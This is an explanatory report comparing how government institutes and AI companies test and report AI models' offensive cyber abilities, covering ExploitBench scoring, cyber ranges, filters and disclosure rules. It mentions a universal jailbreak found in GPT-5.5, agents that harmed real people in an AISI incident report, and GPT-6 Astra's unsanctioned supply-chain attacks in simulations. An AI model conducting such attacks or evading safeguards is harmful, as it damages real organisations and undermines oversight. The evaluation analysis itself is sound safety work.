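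CAISI describes each benchmark and how it calculates the score. Its ExploitBench score is the share of all milestones that the model reached across the 41 flaws. OpenAI's 100% for Astra counts flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, so the two scores can't be compared directly. CAISI also says that it rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, the testing framework that AISI developed, prompted models to continue when they stopped early, and allowed 300 messages per task. It doesn't state how many attempts each model had at a task, which AISI routinely reports.

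The report explains in unusual detail how CAISI ran the models. CAISI reached the American models through cloud services, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled. It used a compressed version that stores the model's numbers with less precision, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. A mistake in this setup could make the model look weaker than it is. To rule this out, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, and got matching results.

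In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a criminal purpose. Reporting only the first result would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

CAISI has not always reported standard errors. Its earlier results table for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, has none. That table lists Opus 4 at 66.7% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 at 65.6%, with nothing to help readers judge whether the difference is meaningful.

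### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% in its own report). K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5.

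K3 also completed the range once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One completion is enough to support that claim, but not to estimate well how often K3 would succeed.

The main weakness of this assessment is that the institutes don't name the American models in their comparisons. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the unnamed group averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for K3. The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, so the group very probably includes at least one model stronger than any in that report. Readers can't tell which one, or how far the models in the group differ. The institutes also say that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones,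 the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts, but don't name those either.

The error bars also changed, from standard errors on CAISI's ExploitBench chart for GLM-5.2 to 95% confidence intervals on the two institutes' chart for K3. A 95% interval usually extends about twice as far from the score as a standard error does, so a reader comparing the charts could wrongly conclude that the second test was much less precise.

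UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary and say that K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so they consider it less certain than the scores of other models, which draw on more tasks and skills.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and three harder ranges

In October 2026 Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI published its own results on 8 December. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute compares the model with Anthropic's strongest from June on three new ranges that have better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

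| Range | Network | Planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Model starts inside. Antivirus on every machine, signed traffic, weaker login methods disabled | Yes, 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10, step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Model starts outside, without login details. Patched machines, accounts with fewer privileges | Yes, 23 steps | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10, step 21 at best |
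| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, and a security review found no known way in | No | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

Kimi was one completion ahead on each of the first two ranges, but AISI calls the models comparable, which is sensible given so few attempts. AISI adds that 10 to 12 attempts per range can't rule out modest differences in either direction. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) correctly gives the Doing Life result as three out of ten attempts. Faisal's article gives the same figures in its text, but one of its headings, "Three of ten networks breached", wrongly implies that Kimi attacked ten different networks.

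AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and tested Kimi as Moonshot offers it to the public. This could have disadvantaged Kimi, but Kimi didn't refuse any task. Each successful run cost about $42, and a run could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the usual limit for The Last Ones.

These results don't disprove Moonshot's claim that it had curbed the model. The table does not include a version of K3.1 Pro without the curbs, and AISI did not test exploit development, where the curbs might have had more effect. But whatever Moonshot removed, the model could still complete an attack on a network with antivirus software and signed traffic. Its three completions can't be compared with K3's single completion of The Last Ones, which is a different and less well defended network.

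A week earlier, AISI had published results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI reports success in "every completed run". It says "completed" because the model finished 11 runs and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out a run that failed for reasons unrelated to the model is reasonable as long as the tester discloses it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions a more awkward problem, a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

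### Timing, access and caveats

AISI tests some closed models before the public can use them, as it did with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra testing was for AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a study of how the model behaves during cyber tests, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after the model's release. The joint assessment of K3 came after Moonshot had put the model online but before it released the weights. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two institutes also published joint pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

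Early access lets an institute warn people sooner, but the company may change the product after the test. During the GPT-5.5 evaluation, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. According to Digital Watch, AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem.

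Both institutes need the company's help to switch off a closed model's filters. They depend less on the developer of an open-weight model, because they can run it themselves once the weights are released. AISI nevertheless tested K3.1 Pro through an online service. In its July post, AISI warns that it had not used the developers' own services for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the real costs might differ from its estimates.

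Test conditions can also differ within one institute. AISI kept the models in the K3.1 Pro tests off the internet, but its August *Incident Report* describes an evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

The publications also differ in whether they name the models they compare. AISI's posts on Mythos Preview and K3.1 Pro name every model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, names the American models used as reference points. Only the joint assessment leaves a group of models unnamed, and the institutes give no reason for this.

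Both institutes publish caveats, but about different things. In its posts on ranges, AISI repeats that nobody defends the network and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The new ranges have antivirus software, but they still have no people responding to attacks and no cloud services. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly in July, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI's caveats in the GLM-5.2 report concern safeguards, hosting and test settings. The report has no comparable warning about how much solving a puzzle or exploiting a known browser flaw differs from a real attack.

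### Compared with the company documents

The system cards would be better if they included most of what the institutes disclose about their procedures, especially error bars and comparisons with other companies' models. CAISI also states whether filters were on for each model, which OpenAI does not specify in its cyber section.

AISI also publishes what its test runs cost. In July, it reported that a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far in The Last Ones. OpenAI's card gives only a relative cost for Irregular's tests.

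The companies do better in other respects. OpenAI let Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, while the institutes' results covered here come from puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks. Anthropic's card gives exact counts for its Firefox test, while CAISI's report gives only percentages and standard errors.

Outsiders can repeat CAISI's cyber tests more easily than AISI's, because CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public. AISI said in the Trends Report that it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Withholding them also makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data, but readers have to rely on AISI's description of what the tasks require.

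Only the companies attach a formal risk level to their results, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. AISI and CAISI describe what a model did and which other models it resembles, and leave governments and companies to decide how to respond.

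## What is left out, and what do laws and standards require?

Companies and institutes publish only part of what they learn from their cyber tests. They withhold some details because attackers could use them, and others because publication would spoil the test or reveal confidential information. They also omit, without giving a reason, details that readers often need to compare two models, such as the number of attempts.

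### Unpatched flaws

OpenAI and Irregular don't name the products in which GPT-6 Astra found zero-days or explain how the exploits work. Anyone who learned the details could use the flaws until the maintainers released patches and users installed them. Even a partial description could help an attacker, because someone who knows which version of which program contains a flaw has far less code to search and can have a model search it.

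This is a strong argument for secrecy, but only until most users have installed the patch. It also does not justify everything OpenAI left out. OpenAI could report how many browsers and operating systems Astra attacked in the expert-led tests, and how many attempts failed, without naming the products. It did something similar for Sandbox Bench, giving totals without naming the programs.

Publishing the number of failed attempts on an unnamed browser would give attackers very little new information. Failure rates might also help them, since someone who knew that an attack works once in fifty attempts would know to keep trying. But AISI already publishes how often models complete its ranges and what the runs cost, and Anthropic published the exact number of successes and attempts for Firefox 147, though those figures concern simulated networks and patched flaws.

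Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during an attempt, are harder to publish safely because the transcript of a successful exploit contains the exploit. The danger is smaller if the maintainers have fixed the flaw, but some machines will still be running old versions, so a tester could reasonably keep even these transcripts private.

### Private tasks and confidential reports

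Testers also keep tasks and solutions private so that later models can't learn the answers in training. But Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

Outsiders find errors in benchmarks they can inspect. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a public customer-service benchmark. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers excluded tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. If a private cyber benchmark contained similar errors, only its owner and a few invited reviewers could find them.

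Companies and governments keep fuller risk and safeguards reports confidential, or publish them only as summaries or with redactions. They may want to protect trade secrets, but security is also a reason, because a detailed account of how a filter recognises requests for exploits would show people how to get past it.

### Omissions without a stated reason

| Missing detail | Example | What a reader could do with it |
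|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per task | OpenAI and Anthropic on ExploitGym, CAISI on ExploitBench | Estimate the uncertainty of the score |
| Error bars | OpenAI and Anthropic on their cyber tests | Judge whether a small lead could be chance |
| Results for each task | OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI | See whether two models fail on the same tasks |
| Names of the models compared | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Check the comparison against other tests |

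Publishing these details wouldn't reveal the tasks or help an attacker much. But leaving them out is not evidence that a company is hiding a bad result, because CAISI, which has no model to sell, also omitted the number of attempts.

Discarded runs are harder to notice. When a report has no note like AISI's on GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run, readers can't tell whether the tester discarded no runs or discarded some without saying so.

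OpenAI records corrections to its Astra system card in a change log. In September 2026, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. It also removed a comparison chart from another section "to reduce confusion". The log doesn't include the old scores or chart, so anyone who had quoted them would need a saved copy of the card to see what changed.

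### Ways to check results without publishing everything

Testers can share confidential material with a reviewer who is free to publish conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) mentions that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. For a test like OpenAI's, a reviewer could read the transcripts, learn the names of the targets, and publicly confirm how many attempts the model made and whether the exploits worked, without anyone having to publish an exploit.

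This arrangement only works if the reviewer can also report unwelcome findings. The note in METR's summary about who wrote, edited and approved the text helps readers judge whether that was possible. There are also few qualified reviewers. OpenAI and AISI both already work with Irregular, so a second opinion may come from the same people as the first.

A third party can also run hidden tests. NIST launched a voluntary programme that does this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers contribute data and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model on data developers can't see. Developers then learn how their model compares with its competitors. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it doesn't yet cover cybersecurity. NIST has also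 warned against drawing broad conclusions from the first results, because the programme still has few datasets.

A cyber test would be hard to keep hidden from the developer of a closed model, because these models usually run on servers that the developer controls or rents, and those servers receive every task the tester sends. The tester must therefore either trust the developer not to keep the tasks or get permission to run the model on the tester's own machines.

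The easiest improvement would be to publish a score for every task under a neutral label such as "task 17", without revealing the task itself. Two models that each make five attempts at ten tasks could both succeed in 30 of the 50 attempts, an average success rate of 60%. Model A might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, while model B solves every task in three of its five attempts. An attacker who can try five times would then get six tasks solved with A and all ten with B. A list of ten scores per model would show this difference, which the average does not.

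A company can also prove later that it had an exploit on a certain date. It creates a file containing its description of the flaw and the exploit, computes a hash (a short string derived from the file), and publishes only the hash. After the maintainers release a patch, the company publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. This proves that the exploit existed, but does not show how many attempts the model needed or how much help it had.

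### What the law requires

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not require a developer that used less computing power to publish anything, no matter how good its model is at hacking.

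A large developer must publish the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, including how it sets and assesses its thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This wording seems to exclude a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge, even if the damage is just as large.

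Because the law requires summaries, a company could probably comply with much less detail than OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The text doesn't mention the number of tasks or attempts, token budgets or error bars. It encourages but doesn't require companies to follow industry best practice in what they disclose.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules cover only information that a company removes from a document, so they do not require a company to explain why it never included the number of attempts in its summary.

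Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, which the law exempts from public records requests. This could matter for a model like Astra, which OpenAI used internally before its release.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. That maximum is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed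 their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits.

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way to show compliance, and that the European Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers dangerous abilities, and the Commission describes it as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

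Companies that sign this chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model. They also agree to publish a summary, as in California, but only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove material from the summary that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models before their release, following an executive order of 2 June. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had not disclosed the framework, its metrics or when companies would begin to use it. At that point, outsiders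 couldn't compare the government's tests with those in the system cards.

### What voluntary guidance recommends

NIST published a draft guide to running and reporting automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that CAISI based the guide partly on its experience testing models with American AI companies. The guide is mainly for the technical staff who run the tests. NIST took comments until 31 March and had listed no final version in its news as of 5 December.

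The draft addresses several omissions in the table above. Princeton University researchers note in their comment that it recommends that testers quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 follows some of these recommendations, but not the one on item-level results.

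The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They ran 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, so they recommend running every task several times and reporting how much the results vary. They also argue that nobody can properly assess an agent's safety without transcripts. In the customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation, which the final scores had not revealed. This is good evidence for letting someone read the transcripts, but a transcript of a wrong refund is much safer to publish than one containing a working exploit. For cyber tests, the argument is stronger for giving trusted reviewers access than for publishing transcripts in full.

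NIST has since published guidance on related subjects. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), released by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The last is to share information publicly. In November, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), released a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies could fill a gap in the published cyber results, which mostly come from models working alone.

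The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes that test AI. Its ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document, *Best Practice*, on 23 July. The document builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators. It recommends that they state the purpose of a test in their report and score every model by the same criteria. If they change the procedure along the way, for example by rewording prompts until a model stops refusing, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. *Best Practice* also recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they stay out of training data.

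The network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Almost all the cyber tests described above are agentic. The network says many of its practices still apply to them, and refers evaluators to NIST's draft and a protocol by METR for the rest.

The network notes in a footnote that the EU code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A cyber test has internal validity if it measures hacking ability rather than, for example, a fault in the test environment. External validity means the result holds under real conditions, which is hard to show with a cyber range that nobody defends. Reproducibility requires a record of the settings. These requirements are stricter than any in California's law, but a company can meet them in its report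 to the regulator without publishing the evidence.

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a 2025 reporting standard for documents such as system cards. It covers what a test measures, how the company ran it, and how the results influenced the company's decisions. Its first version is for chemical and biological tests, but most of what it covers applies equally to cyber tests. A cyber version would also need to cover details such as the scaffold, the token budget, the state of the filters and the target's defences.

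### How much testers report in practice

In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited how often published results include basic information about the test. It combined results from testing tools, public leaderboards and direct contributions in one database, which holds 101,955 results from 30 organisations and covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The benchmarks are of all kinds, not only cyber, so the findings describe AI testing in general.

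The audit covers 50,461 units, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For each unit, it checks whether the database contains the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens. Agentic benchmarks also need the scaffold and the evaluation plan and limits. At least one of the required settings was missing for 96.5% of the units. The evaluation plan and limits were both missing for every agentic unit.

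The database may lack a setting that the tester published elsewhere, such as in the text of a system card. For example, Anthropic states its 300-turn limit for ExploitBench in prose, where a tool that collects scores from leaderboards wouldn't find it. The audit is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to find settings alongside scores than of how many testers never disclosed them. The same caution applies to its comparison of developers with outside testers, which covered 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

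Readers may be unable to estimate a result's error even from a complete entry, because the minimum settings don't include the number of attempts.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers have no second measurement to compare. A second measurement is even harder to get for private cyber tests such as Sandbox Bench, because nobody else can run them without the owner's help.

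How often parties disagreed depends on which results are counted. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one party, 7.2% showed a difference above the audit's 5% threshold. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported on a metric, 94 (51.9%) did. The second figure is more relevant to someone comparing two organisations' scores for the same model, but it comes from a small and probably unrepresentative part of the database.

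The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 41 tasks, like ExploitBench, a difference of three solved tasks amounts to 7.3 percentage points, and a model could solve three more or fewer tasks if the same test were run again. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance. Others may come from different settings, and the missing fields would have helped to explain those.

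## Why does the same model or benchmark get different scores in different reports?

Testers have published ExploitBench scores of 57%, 60% and 69% for Claude Mythos Preview, and have credited it with complete exploits for 16, 18 or 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. None of these figures is a mistake. They differ because testers run the attempts differently and use different methods to turn ExploitBench's detailed record of every attempt into one number.

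### What ExploitBench records

Each task is a known, patched flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description and debugging tools, but no ready-made input that triggers the flaw. It can submit exploit code any number of times, and a program checks each submission for 16 milestones, which Lee and Brumley call capability flags and sort into five tiers. The last two columns show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier at least once in three attempts.

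| Tier | Milestones | What the exploit does | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 3 | Triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | 4 | Reads, writes or forges objects inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | Reads or writes memory outside the sandbox, or learns where programs sit in it | 21 | 2 |
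| 1 | 2 | Redirects the program, then runs arbitrary code | 18 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 never achieved arbitrary code execution in these runs, so its one entry in tier 1 is for redirecting the program. If triggering the flaw counted as success, as in many older benchmarks, Mythos Preview would score 90% and GPT-5.5 66%. If only arbitrary code execution counted, they would score 44% and 0%.

For the higher tiers, the grading program sets a fresh challenge, such as reading a random number from a memory address that the model couldn't know in advance. The exploit has to pass three such rounds. The model keeps each milestone it earns for the rest of the attempt, even if its later submissions fail, so it can earn ten milestones without any single submission achieving all ten. The attempt ends when the model achieves arbitrary code execution, stops working or has used 300 turns, each consisting of thinking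 followed by a tool call.

### Turning milestones into a score

Suppose a test divides the exploitation of one flaw into 16 milestones, and a model makes three attempts. The attempts earn 4, 9 and 10 milestones, covering 12 different milestones between them, and the third achieves arbitrary code execution. A tester who averages the attempts reports 48%. A tester who counts each milestone reached in any attempt reports 12 out of 16, or 75%. A tester who gives full credit for arbitrary code execution reports 100%.

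An attempt can reach the top milestone without earning every one below it, because the exploit must request a check from the grading program for each milestone and may not need some of the steps. Lee and Brumley explain in *Real exploitation is a ladder* that the benchmark's public leaderboard therefore gives full credit to an attempt that reaches the top. OpenAI follows the same rule but pools five attempts per flaw. CAISI reports the percentage of available milestones captured and doesn't mention pooling or full credit.

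Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives three measures: the average number of milestones per attempt, a percentage called "Cap%" that pools three attempts per flaw, and the number of complete exploits. Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 milestones (67.5%), had a Cap% of 78%, and produced 132 complete exploits in 410 attempts (32%). A headline writer could use any of the three percentages.

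Mythos Preview has scores under more of these rules than any other model. In the runs "with reminders", the scaffold prompted the model to keep working or submit what it had.

| What the score counts | Published by | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average milestones per attempt | Public leaderboard, 18 May | 9.55 of 16 (60%) | 9.90 of 16 (62%) |
| Pooled attempts, full credit for arbitrary code execution | Public leaderboard, June | 68% | 69% |
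| Share of available milestones | CAISI | Not reported | 57.2% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution in at least one of three attempts | Lee and Brumley | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| The same, in at least one of all six attempts | Cheng and colleagues | 21 of 41 (51%), both modes combined | |

The leaderboard ranks models by "mean capability", a misleading label. Epoch AI, which charts the results, describes the measure as the average fraction of milestones across attempts, but that average is about 60% for Mythos Preview. The 68% must come from pooled attempts, because the averages the leaderboard lists for each flaw are too low to produce it. It fits Anthropic's definition of Cap%.

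There is no fixed conversion between one tester's scores and another's. On the leaderboard, Mythos Preview scores 69% and GPT-5.5 scores 34% with reminders, a gap of 35 points. In CAISI's tests, which also used reminders, they score 57.2% and 40.7%, a gap of 16.5 points. Pooling could explain why Mythos Preview scores higher on the leaderboard, but not why GPT-5.5 scores lower there. Something else must also differ, perhaps the scaffold, which CAISI rebuilt, or the model version.

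Even one tester's scores can be hard to compare over time. When OpenAI changed its ExploitBench rule for the Astra card, it also updated the software that runs the tests, so readers can't tell how much of the slight rise in scores came from the new rule.

CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks later, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI reported 24%, and neither document explains the change. If all 16 milestones are available for every flaw, the difference is about 17 of 656 milestones. The institutes may have run the test again or scored it differently, but the later document doesn't describe a scoring rule.

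### What pooling does to a score

The effect of pooling is easiest to work out for a task that each attempt either passes or fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to three attempts, the number that the leaderboard pools, and to five.

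| Chance in one attempt | At least one success in three | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

Pooling also changes the gap between models. If two models succeed in 2% and 20% of attempts, pooling five attempts widens the gap from 18 points to nearly 58. For models that succeed in 60% and 90% of attempts, the gap shrinks from 30 points to about one, so pooling hides almost all of the difference in reliability between strong models.

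A tester who has made more than k attempts can estimate pass@k without throwing any of them away. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in five attempts gives ten possible groups of three, of which four contain no success, so the estimate is 60%. Anthropic instead picks three of its five attempts at random to calculate Cap%. A flaw that the model exploited only once in five attempts therefore has a 60% chance of counting as exploited. Averaging over all ten groups would remove this bit of luck.

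Astra's 100% and Mythos 5's 78% can also be roughly compared, although the first pools five attempts and the second pools three. Each further attempt should add less than the one before, because it can add only what the earlier attempts missed. Going from one attempt to three raised Mythos 5's score by 10.5 points, from 67.5% to 78%. Two more attempts should add no more than that, so its five-attempt score should be at most 89%. If Anthropic also gives full credit for arbitrary code execution, the difference in attempts accounts for at most about half of the 22-point gap. The rest could come from a better model, a different scaffold or Astra's familiarity with old flaws, which OpenAI suspects inflated Astra's score.

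### The budget

A low turn limit can reduce a strong model's score more than a weak one's. When Mythos Preview fully exploited a flaw, it typically finished between turns 110 and 200, although its fastest attempt on one flaw took only 94. With a limit of 100 turns instead of 300, it would have lost most of its complete exploits. According to Lee and Brumley, the weaker models in the same test mostly failed for reasons other than running out of turns. The lower limit would therefore have reduced their scores less and made the models look more alike.

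Testers also disagree about what to limit. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a cost limit penalizes models with expensive tokens, and a time limit penalizes models whose provider is slow that day. They point out that in ExploitGym, which allowed two hours, the number of turns completed varied about eightfold between models. But in Lee and Brumley's tests, the amount of text that models wrote per turn varied about threefold, so a 300-turn limit favors models that think at length.

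A test may have a second limit that the tester doesn't report. ExploitBench's standard settings end an attempt after five hours, even if the model has turns left. Anthropic raised this to 12 hours for its Opus 5 tests, because at high reasoning settings the model could have run out of time before it ran out of turns. Two testers can therefore both accurately report a limit of 300 turns but give a slow model very different amounts of time.

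### The scaffold

GPT-5.5's results show how much a scaffold can affect a score. Lee and Brumley ran the model in their own plain scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each with and without reminders. The model gets a reminder after 50 turns without submitting anything, after using three quarters of its turns, and when it stops early.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.5 | Flaws on which it reached tier 3 or higher | Leaderboard score |
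|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13 | 29% |
| Plain, with reminders | 22 | 34% |
| Codex | 20 | 33% |
| Codex, with reminders | 32 | 41% |

In Codex with reminders, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview did in the plain scaffold, which was 35. It still achieved arbitrary code execution, the highest tier, on far fewer flaws than Mythos Preview: at most two, and only in Codex. Codex cost about $10 per attempt, compared with $51 for the plain scaffold.

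Reminders can reverse a ranking. Without them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13, but with them, Gemini reached it on only 8 and GPT-5.5 on 22. Gemini's score fell partly because failed connections to its provider became about three times as common and cut attempts short. A reader can't distinguish these failures from a lack of skill using the scores alone.

Lee and Brumley use the plain scaffold without reminders for their main measurement because, with reminders, scores depend on following instructions as well as on hacking. The plain scaffold is sensible for comparing models but a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve, because attackers can use Codex and tell a model to keep going. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) also uses ExploitBench to study this problem, comparing runs in which the agent stops when it chooses with runs in which the scaffold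 summarizes the work so far and has the agent continue.

### Filters

Anthropic's paired products give an idea of how much filters can lower a score. With reminders, Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 of the 16 milestones, and Opus 4.8, the fallback for the filtered Fable 5.1, averaged 5.56. The filters would therefore lower the score by about seven milestones per attempt without changing the underlying model.

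Filters can also affect a test without the tester noticing. A provider may quietly pass a request about hacking to a weaker model, and the tester then records the weaker model's result under the stronger model's name. Lee and Brumley check for this and exclude the affected attempts. They also enrolled in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for security researchers, and warn that people with ordinary accounts should expect some refusals. *ExploitGym* also reports that safeguards were disabled under such programmes for its main experiments.

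CAISI's test with filters on also uses ExploitBench, but it scores the models differently. CAISI gave them ten of the tasks and counted how many messages, out of 300, they completed before they refused or a filter blocked them. A high number means that the safeguards allowed the work to continue, even if the model never built an exploit.

### Tasks and targets

ExploitGym had 898 tasks in May 2026 and 869 in the version that Anthropic and OpenAI used later. The number of tasks from ordinary programs fell from 520 to 502, from V8 from 185 to 181, and from the Linux kernel from 193 to 186. This has little effect on percentages, since 157 solved tasks are 17.5% of the old set and 18.1% of the new one. The newer version's rules could affect scores more, since OpenAI reports that models can no longer install extra software during a run and have no internet access.

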